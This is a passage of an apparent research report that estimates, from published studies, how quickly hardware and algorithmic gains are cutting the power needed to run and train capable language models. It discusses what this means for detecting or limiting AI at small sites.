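A thousandfold cut in energy would let a one-megawatt data hall do the work of a one-gigawatt campus. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. At a factor of 1.4 a year, that is 6.91 / 0.336, or about 20.5 years.

| Yearly hardware gain | Basis | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
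| 1.19 | memory bandwidth per watt | 13 years | 26 years | 39 years |
| 1.28 | 8-bit operations, H100 to Rubin | 9 years | 19 years | 28 years |
| 1.40 | Epoch AI, leading chips | 7 years | 14 years | 21 years |
| 1.55 | 16-bit operations, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 5 years | 10 years | 16 years |

A forecast that chips will do 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year looks slightly too high for generating text, given the evidence on constant precision and memory. Better chips alone would not let a megawatt do the work of today's largest sites until the 2040s or later. Any faster fall in power would have to come from better algorithms, whose gains combine with those from hardware.

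### How long the trend can last

Gains in computing's energy efficiency have already slowed once. Koomey's law is the observation that computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000. Ho and colleagues cite later work that puts the doubling time since 2000 at 2.7 years, which means annual improvement fell from 59% to 29%. Until the 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, but then current leaking through switched-off transistors made further reductions difficult. The slowdown shows that a rate can halve even after holding for half a century, though Koomey's law only describes past progress and sets no limit on future gains.

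Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs will keep improving at recent rates. They see lower precision and joining several pieces of silicon into one chip as short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish.

Ho and colleagues estimate how far present technology can go. They consider CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all processors, and add up the energy of the transistors and wires that one 4-bit operation needs:

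E = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

Here Q is the energy to switch a transistor, N is the number of transistors switched, C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, W is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Voltage matters most because it is squared, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy in the wires by a factor of 12. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew values at random to get a distribution for the maximum efficiency.

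"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" puts the maximum efficiency at 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule as a central estimate. Converted to 16-bit operations, that is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, and one standard deviation spans about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency grows 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038.

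Rubin allows a more direct comparison because it does 4-bit arithmetic. It performs 15.2 trillion operations per joule, and the ceiling is about 310 times higher, which leaves 17 years of progress at 40% a year. The remaining room is larger than the H100's because the conversion assumed that energy falls with the square of the number of bits, and real chips save less. On the central estimate, the trend would stop before chips became a thousand times as efficient as Rubin, although a thousandfold gain is within the range of uncertainty.

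This ceiling applies to digital chips that separate memory from arithmetic and lose the energy of each switching step as heat. It does not cover analog circuits, computing inside the memory, optical connections or reversible logic, which recovers part of the switching energy. The ceiling may even be too high for present designs, at least for generating text, because the model includes only the wires inside an arithmetic unit, not the longer connection to external memory. The ceiling also does not set a minimum power for a given capability, since better algorithms can reduce the number of operations.

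Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, sets a more basic minimum. It holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2.) Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10^-14 joules for a 4-bit operation. If each operation erased 30 bits, to match the smallest number of transistors in the model, the chip would still use some 760,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take 40 years, so the principle puts no practical limit on chips in the next two decades. Reversible logic could in principle go below the minimum by not erasing bits.

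The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which shows that physics allows general intelligence at that power. But the brain stores and processes information in the same tissue, works with slow electrical and chemical signals, and took a very long time to evolve, so its power use is no basis for predicting when engineers could match it or for assuming that silicon can. Attempts to imitate it are still at an early stage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists SpikeGPT, a language model with brain-like signalling, as using about a fifth of the usual energy, but the largest version in that comparison has only 216 million parameters.

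## How fast smaller models match earlier frontier models

So far, better models have cut the number of operations needed faster than better chips have cut the energy each operation uses. On LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1,275. Google's Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model released a year later, scores 1,286. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 4 bits each, those parameters would fill 900 GB and need a machine like the DGX B200, which draws about 17 kW at the site. Gemma 2 needs about 14 GB and runs on one gaming card, in a computer that draws perhaps 0.8 kW.

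If the parameter count is right, the power needed to run one copy fell about twentyfold in a year on the same chips. But the votes reflect only which chat replies people prefer, and other measures give quite different rates.

### Where the savings come from

A developer can get the same performance out of a smaller model by training it for longer. The extra training happens once, and the smaller model then uses less compute for every token, so total compute falls if people use the model enough. Under a rule of thumb from 2022, training to a given performance takes the least compute at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. In July 2024 it scored 48% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, one point below what Anthropic's Claude 2 had scored a year earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, a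 set of very hard science questions with four options each, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while Claude 2 scored 35%.

Better data also helps. Microsoft trained Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, heavily on text that other models had generated for training. It scored 71% on MMLU-Pro in December 2024. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model ten months earlier, had scored 70%.

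In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to many questions, often including the reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of the same model that it had trained on output from its much larger R1, and that version scored 62%. Part of the gain comes from writing out long chains of reasoning, so the energy per answer rose even though the energy per token did not. Distillation also requires someone to train the large model first.

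Mixture-of-experts models also save computation, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba released two models of almost equal total size on the same day in April 2025. Qwen3 32B is dense, meaning it uses all of its parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B is sparse and uses about 3 billion, so it does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic. The sparse model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, against 67% for the dense model, and 78% on MMLU-Pro, against 80%. The gap was much larger in open-ended chat, where tests for *Intelligence per Watt* found that the dense model's replies equalled or beat those of a larger model 76% of the time and the sparse model's did so only 47% of the time. The sparse model also needs about as much memory as the dense one.

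*Intelligence per Watt* also measured the effect of rounding the weights, testing eight open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Going from 16 to 4 bits cut the energy by a factor of 3 to 3.5, close to the fourfold cut in data, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each of the two steps. Qwen3 14B fell from 54.5% to 49% on SuperGPQA, an exam covering 285 graduate-level subjects. At 4 bits, it still did slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 16 bits, and its weights took up less memory, 7 GB against 8 GB.

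Models keep a key-value cache because of attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) names multi-head latent attention as one of the techniques behind DeepSeek-V3. With this technique, the model stores a compressed summary of each token and expands it when needed. In DeepSeek's published design, the summary is about 35,000 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a context of 100,000 tokens takes 3.5 GB, compared with 26 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. The saving grows with the length of the context, so it matters much more for an agent than for a short question.

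Anyone who combines these savings with the gains from better chips could count the saving from rounding twice, because chip makers' headline figures already include the move to 4-bit arithmetic.

### A million questions on small models

The largest study of how much small models can do per unit of power is *Intelligence per Watt*, by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. They tested more than 20 "local" models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters, on eight accelerators ranging from an Apple desktop computer to the B200. The models answered about a million queries, each a single question with a single reply. Half were real ChatGPT prompts and half were reasoning questions, mostly from science and mathematics. Another 38,500 came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

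Most of the reasoning and exam questions have a known answer. For the chat prompts, a judge model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, and the group counted a win or a tie as a success. The table shows each year's best local model on the best local chip. The last column shows the chip's implied average power draw, calculated by dividing the success rate by the accuracy per watt.

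| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, with an estimated factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better hardware. Accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long each reply took, rose 18-fold over the 16 months to August 2025. Better models again contributed a factor of about 3, and better chips contributed the rest.

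The study's most quoted figure is that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries. A query counts as handled if any of the 20 or more models got it right, so the figure assumes a perfect way of choosing a model for each query. The best single model handled about 71%, and it was much better at chat (89%) than at the reasoning questions (65%).

Qwen3-235B, the opponent in the chat comparison, is only loosely a frontier model. It averaged 71.8% on the three sets of reasoning and exam questions, six points less than GPT-5. A small model that ties with it in conversation has matched a good open-weight model, which may be some months behind the best closed one.

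### Why accuracy per watt is hard to use

In the table, the factor of 3.1 is the ratio of the two success rates, 71.3 to 23.2, and the factor of 1.7 is the ratio of the two power draws, 293 watts to 171. The metric doesn't include speed, so a chip that draws little power but takes a long time over each answer does very well. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3 4B at 4 bits achieved about seven times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max with the same model, but needed 37 seconds per query instead of 3.5. Its advantage in accuracy per joule was only twofold.

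Accuracy also has a ceiling. A local model that answered every query correctly would improve on the 2025 result by a factor of 1.4. After that, the share of the gain attributed to models would stay at zero, even if later models used much less computation. So the threefold gain since 2023 is a poor guide to the next few years.

The bigger problem with using accuracy per joule to estimate a power footprint is that it does not hold capability fixed. Suppose one model answers 40% of queries correctly at 100 joules per query, and another answers 80% correctly at 200 joules per query. Their accuracy per joule is the same, but if the extra questions are beyond the first model, running it twice won't answer them.

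The same data allow a rough estimate of how far power needs have fallen at a fixed level of capability. In 2023, a 23% success rate required a chip drawing 293 watts. In the phone test, Qwen3 4B reached 38% at 9.5 watts. The power needed to do at least as well as the 2023 model had fallen about thirtyfold in two years, although the phone was slow and the test used a smaller selection of questions. Accuracy per watt seems to understate the fall at this low level of capability.

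These figures cover only the accelerator, which on Apple's machines means the GPU, excluding the CPU and power-supply losses. The group estimates the error of its software readings at 10 to 15%. It also ran one query at a time, as a single-user machine would. On a B200 running Qwen3 8B, this used 6,449 joules per query, compared with 548 when queries ran in batches of 64.

### One gaming card

Epoch AI measured how many months small models lag behind frontier models. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models small enough for a single NVIDIA gaming card, and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. On average, the small-model line trailed by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on a composite index from the company Artificial Analysis, and 12.4 on LM Arena. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond with 32 billion parameters,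 seven months after OpenAI's o1 had reached 75%.

NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 graphics card at 575 watts. A whole computer with this card, running a model that scores about as well as the previous year's frontier models, draws less power than the average American household's 1.2 kW.

The card's 32 GB of memory limits the size of the model. Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 2 GB for software and 6.6 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can now write 20,000 tokens in one reply. A cache for that many tokens takes 15 GB, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits shrinks to about 25 billion parameters. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context would need some 80 GB for the cache alone, two and a half times the card's memory, unless the model uses a form of attention that needs less memory. The lag of 6 to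 12 months therefore applies to short questions.

The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI repeated the finding in December 2025 without adding newer data. On LM Arena, small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so the gap was closing on that measure.

### Open-weight models in 2026

More recent figures compare open-weight models of any size with closed ones. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap is 8 points, about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

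The lag is longer for cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to get through, it matched only the older Opus 4.5, a lag of seven months. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in this field at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

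These models are too big for a gaming graphics card and need a server. Combined with the 2025 results for small models, this gives a rough timetable for short tasks. About four to seven months after a capability appears at the frontier, anyone with one large server can run something comparable, and within about a year a home computer may be enough. The timetable shows when the power requirement becomes small, but not how far it has fallen, because the closed companies don't publish how much power their own models needed.

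### Tests that flatter small models

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than the scores suggest. In Epoch's table, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, a point more than OpenAI's o1-mini, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 52% to o1-mini's 74%. The model may have been tuned to GPQA-Diamond, a science test, or the difference may arise because a small model can learn to reason well more easily than it can store many facts. Either way, matching o1-mini on one test is weak evidence of how it would do on other tasks.

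Long tasks matter more because the dangers people worry about most involve agents working for hours or days. In its first summary of *Intelligence per Watt*, the Stanford group left out agent tasks and long documents, on which it said local models trail by up to 45 percentage points. A later appendix includes 80 command-line tasks from the TerminalBench benchmark and 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

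| Task and model | Machine | Tasks completed | Chip power | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, MiniMax-M2.5 | eight H100s | 39.7% | 1,151 W | 2.3 kJ |
| Command line, MiniMax-M2.5 | Apple M4 Max | 37.5% | 295 W | 6.6 kJ |
| Command line, gpt-oss-120b | eight H100s | 30.4% | 1,024 W | 3.1 kJ |
| Command line, gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 28.2% | 268 W | 8.4 kJ |
| Assistant, MiniMax-M2.5 | eight H100s | 16.4% | 1,558 W | 7.3 kJ |
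| Assistant, MiniMax-M2.5 | Apple M4 Max | 14.2% | 305 W | 15.7 kJ |

Moving a model to the desktop machine lowered its score by only about two percentage points, even though the weights had to be rounded to fit. The machine drew about a quarter of the power but took roughly ten times as long, so it used two to three times the energy. This makes it harder to stop a dangerous system by cutting its power, because the smaller load is harder to notice and a patient operator can wait for the slower results.

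But gpt-oss-120b, which handled 71% of the single-turn queries, completed less than a third of the command-line tasks on either machine. Qwen3-235B, the standard of comparison in the chat tests, completed 5.5% of the assistant tasks. The study ran no closed frontier models on these tasks, so it does not show how far the local models trail them. The exercise covered 245 tasks, and the group calls it a sanity check. The reported times of 1 to 52 seconds per query also look very short for tasks with many steps, and may refer to single calls to the model. If so, the energy for a whole task would be several times higher.

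AISI also found that open-weight models lagged further behind on long cyber tasks (seven months) than on narrow ones (four months). It seems reasonable to add several months to the published lags for any danger that depends on sustained work, though nobody has measured this difference for models that fit on one card.

### Small models and misuse

Some harms can be done with systems much less capable than a frontier agent. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND studied open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In the first of the study's two parts, he collected scores for over 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and worked out how large a model had to be to reach a given average on six benchmarks. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

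For the second part, he took documented cases of fraud, disinformation and similar abuse, measured the computation that small models would need to produce the same amount of material, and varied the assumptions at random. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all the cases. They also took less computation than ordinary business and research uses of AI, so a rule strict enough to block them would also block much legitimate work.

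Puri says that models of this size have not yet been fully proven good enough to do the damage, and that developers may have tuned many of them to the benchmarks. The tenfold fall also applies to a modest level of performance, on a leaderboard where the top score was 52%. According to Epoch AI, that leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the rate describes 2024 and the start of 2025.

Cutting the power has probably never been much of a check on harms of this kind. The load is a desktop computer, so the authorities would have to find the person using it by other means. Falling power needs matter more for capabilities that still require a data centre.

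### Prices as a stand-in for energy

Few people publish energy figures for old and new models at equal performance, but prices are widely available. Epoch AI reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, gives a median fall of 50-fold per year.

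*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds that prices fall much more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year. It measures the price of running a whole benchmark at a given score, using questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Longer replies may explain much of the difference, because the price per token ignores length and Epoch AI has found that the average output of reasoning models grows fivefold a year. If the price of a token falls 50-fold while replies become five times as long, the price of an answer falls tenfold. This agreement with the MIT result is partly luck, since the two studies cover different models and periods, but the calculation shows why the price of finishing a task is the better measure.

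Even that price can move separately from energy use, because electricity is a small part of what customers pay. At 2 to 6 joules per token, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on recent chips, a million tokens take 0.6 to 1.7 kilowatt-hours, which cost 6 to 17 cents at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, according to *Small models, big threats*, and about a fifteenth of that, $8, two years later for GPT-4.1, which performs at least as well on many tests. If GPT-4.1 uses as much energy as DeepSeek-R1, electricity accounts for 1 or 2% of its price. The rest pays for chips, buildings, staff and profit, and competition can push it down without any energy savings.

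*Intelligence per Watt* gives a small example of prices that don't track energy use. In August 2025, the marketplace OpenRouter charged nothing for Qwen3 4B, 13.8 cents per million output tokens for Qwen3 8B, and 12.4 cents for the larger Qwen3 14B. In the study's own measurements on a B200, Qwen3 14B used nearly 30% more energy per query than Qwen3 8B.

Falling prices also reflect better hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported nearly twice as much agent work, presumably because newer chips have better memory and faster links. Anyone who divides a fall in price by the growth in arithmetic alone would credit that gain to better models.

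### A yearly rate for run-time gains

The measures are easier to compare as yearly factors.

| Measure | Reported change | Yearly factor | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt, *Intelligence per Watt* | 5.3-fold in 2 years | 2.3 | lower chip power, higher success rate |
| Accuracy per joule, *Intelligence per Watt* | 18-fold in 16 months | 9 | faster chips, higher success rate |
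| Model size for a 35% score, *Small models, big threats* | about tenfold in a year | 10 | leaves out longer replies |
| Price per token, GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 | 15-fold in about 2 years | 4 | profit margins, chips |
| Price of a benchmark score, *The Price of Progress* | 5 to 10-fold a year | 5–10 | competition, chips |
| Price per token, Epoch AI's median | 50-fold a year | 50 | competition, chips, longer replies |

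The price of reaching a given benchmark score is probably the best starting point, because it holds performance fixed and includes every token used. Better chips lower that price by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4 a year, if their gains per dollar are similar to their gains per watt. Dividing that out leaves a fall of roughly 4 to 8 times a year. Competition explains part of the remaining fall, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

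A reasonable estimate is that better models cut the energy needed for a fixed score on short tasks by a factor of 3 to 5 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold saving takes about three to four years, compared with 14 to 26 years from better chips alone. There is too little evidence to estimate a separate rate for long agent tasks, but small models do noticeably worse on them, so the lower end of the range is the safer assumption.

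## The power needed for training and how fast it falls

Anyone who already has a model's weights doesn't need to train it, so the power needed for training matters only to someone who has to build a model or substantially improve one. Barnett warns that the compute required is falling, and that people may eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters or, in the extreme case, on a single consumer graphics card.

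### The energy in one training run

Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, two to run the model forward, as in inference, and four to compute how to change the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure and estimates that the run drew 22 MW. Its estimates for other models are 4.8 MW for GPT-3 in 2020, 19 MW for GPT-4 in 2023 and 110 MW for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025. Most of the growth in power comes from using more chips, since the power per chip rises by only a few percent a year.

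For a worked example, take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about the size of the run behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest as of October 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The other inputs are round assumptions, not figures from a developer. Each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, and draws 1.4 kW with its share of servers and cooling. The energy is then

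5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) × 1,400 = 1.75 × 10^15 joules

or about 490 gigawatt-hours (GWh), as much as 46,000 average American households use in a year. Over 100 days, a common length for frontier runs, it takes about 200 MW and 145,000 chips. One copy of a trillion-parameter model on a DGX B200 draws less than a ten-thousandth of that.

The weakest assumption is that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI has seen training runs reach between 17% and 55%, which would put the example's energy use between about 350 and 1,150 GWh. Newer chips use less energy. Epoch AI calculates that 10 GW of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, working mostly at 8 bits, could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, the example would need only 100 MW.

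### A slower run on less power

The same energy can come from a large supply over a short time or a small one over a long time.

| Length of the run | Continuous power | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 675 MW | 480,000 |
| 100 days | 200 MW | 145,000 |
| 1 year | 55 MW | 40,000 |
| 3 years | 18 MW | 13,000 |
| 10 years | 5.5 MW | 4,000 |
| 55 years | 1 MW | 700 |

The lower rows are of little practical use, both because the chips would wear out and because someone who starts later can use better methods and finish first. If the energy needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, the fastest plan on a fixed power supply is to wait until the run would take 1/ln(g) years and then start. With a threefold yearly fall, that run would take about 11 months. On 1 MW, a developer following this plan would wait three years and nine months, train for 11 months, and finish about 50 years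 before someone who started today.

A developer can therefore stretch the example from 100 days to 11 months and cut its power from 200 MW to about 60 MW, but a run longer than 11 months would only lose time. The limit is looser for someone who can't get better algorithms. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year, runs of up to three years make sense, and 18 MW would be enough. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, developers who can't make their runs any longer may have to add training hardware faster than in the past.

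### Three ways to estimate the algorithmic gain

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. It adds a term for time, so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, and fits the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. It therefore fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year, with an interval of about 2 to 5.

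The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as training a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. It also measures prediction error, which is only loosely related to what a model can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more directly. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, C. They then assumed that

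C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is the capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by an average k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6.

Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The result therefore depends heavily on a dozen models from one company. The yearly factor is 5 for the first Llama family, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when the group followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

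*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index and tracked, from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute any model had used to reach each one. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of the data was nearly 60-fold.

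Some of Scher's trend lines pass through only two or three models, and the rates of decline for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A single inefficient model at the start of a line can make the later fall look enormous. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

In one of Scher's comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, in reasoning mode, beat the company's Qwen2.5 72B, which was seven and a half months older, with an eleventh of the training compute. On the H100 assumptions above, a one-megawatt site would need nearly a year to train the older model and about a month to train the newer one. But the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, so part of the energy use moved from training to inference, which Scher's method doesn't count.

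### Reaching a level first and reaching it again

The estimates also differ because some concern capabilities that no model has yet, and others concern capabilities that already exist. Developing a new capability usually takes more compute than anyone has used before, but a developer reproducing an existing one can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's output, and plan around a result known to be possible. The argument about small hidden sites concerns existing capabilities.

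*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured both cases with the same data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model on scores on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a longer-term growth rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first in models whose training runs are too large to hide in an ordinary building.

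Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell quickly. Among ten major developers, the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score shrank 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold. This figure is hard to interpret because one unusually efficient or specially tuned model is enough to produce it.

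The power needed for training depends as much on the developer's skill as on the date. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft needed a sixtieth of the compute that a typical small developer needed for the same performance, and DeepSeek needed a little under half. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A secret project without an experienced team could easily need ten times the power that the best published result suggests.

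| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly factor | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2–5 |
| Mertens and colleagues, progress shared by all developers | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest run by a major developer | a low MMLU-Pro score | 7 | not given |
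| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 38 benchmarks | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI, smallest run by any developer | Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |

The yearly factors for Mertens and colleagues are conversions of their totals for the whole period.

The training requirement for an existing capability seems to fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. The lower end is well supported for pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that it also agrees with an estimate of 3.2 for the algorithmic part of the fall in inference prices. The upper end allows for distillation and later training stages, which the pre-training studies exclude. Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 may describe what the most efficient developers have achieved on benchmarks, but it probably includes some tuning to the tests.

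A small data hall could already handle the final training run for a model not far behind the frontier of its time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model of this kind from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher cites. On H100s, that would take about 3.7 GWh, or 1 MW for five months. The figure leaves out failed runs, experiments and the compute behind any stronger model whose output went into the training data, so a newcomer would need more to catch up.

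### Whether the gains reach small projects

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone. The trend in the 2024 study implies that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change in basic design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. When the researchers added published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total at small scale was still below 100.

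Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. The group compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text strictly in order. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If that trend continues to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the advantage grows to several hundredfold. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

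This protects less against small sites than it seems to. At the speed assumed above, a single H100 does 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds. A one-megawatt site does 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about 13 hours and could do 9 × 10^24 in a year. Such a site has a large amount of compute by the standard of these experiments, and whoever controls it can use nearly everything that developers learned up to 2023.

The objection matters more for future progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until the developer has enough compute to use it. Such advances would help the biggest companies reach new capabilities but do little to shrink the training run needed for an old one. The paper also says that past progress has been conclusively shown to favour large scales. That seems too strong, because the models in Gundlach and colleagues'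 experiments had at most 29 million parameters. The large gains are therefore extrapolations, and they depend on an LSTM trend that is sensitive to small errors.

The study also stops at 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and takes its figures for better data from other papers. Reinforcement learning and better data may be what helped small models most in the following two years, when Mertens and colleagues saw the compute needed for a fixed score fall so quickly. The evidence on scale favors the lower half of the 3-to-10 range for long forecasts, but it gives little reason to expect the decline to stop soon.

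### Improving a model that already exists

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes much less power and compute than training a model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that Google drew 2 MW to train its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM in 2022. Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, took 0.17 MW and added too little compute to change PaLM's rounded total. Minerva, a version trained further on mathematics and science, took 0.33 MW and added about 8% to PaLM's compute.

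Reinforcement learning takes more energy per FLOP than pre-training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts, like all text generation, leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. Scher thinks that everything after pre-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data, but he names Grok 4 as one that used a lot of compute after pre-training.

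For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an extra 10% would take a one-megawatt site about two weeks at pre-training efficiency, and perhaps a few months if generating the attempts is much less efficient. For the 5 × 10^26 FLOP example, an extra 10% would take the same site more than five years, or a 20 MW site 100 days.

That energy can improve a model a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer. Someone who starts from good open weights may therefore get a substantially better model with a small fraction of the power the original developer used. A limit on the size of new training runs would do little to prevent this if it counted only the added compute.

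### One run over many sites

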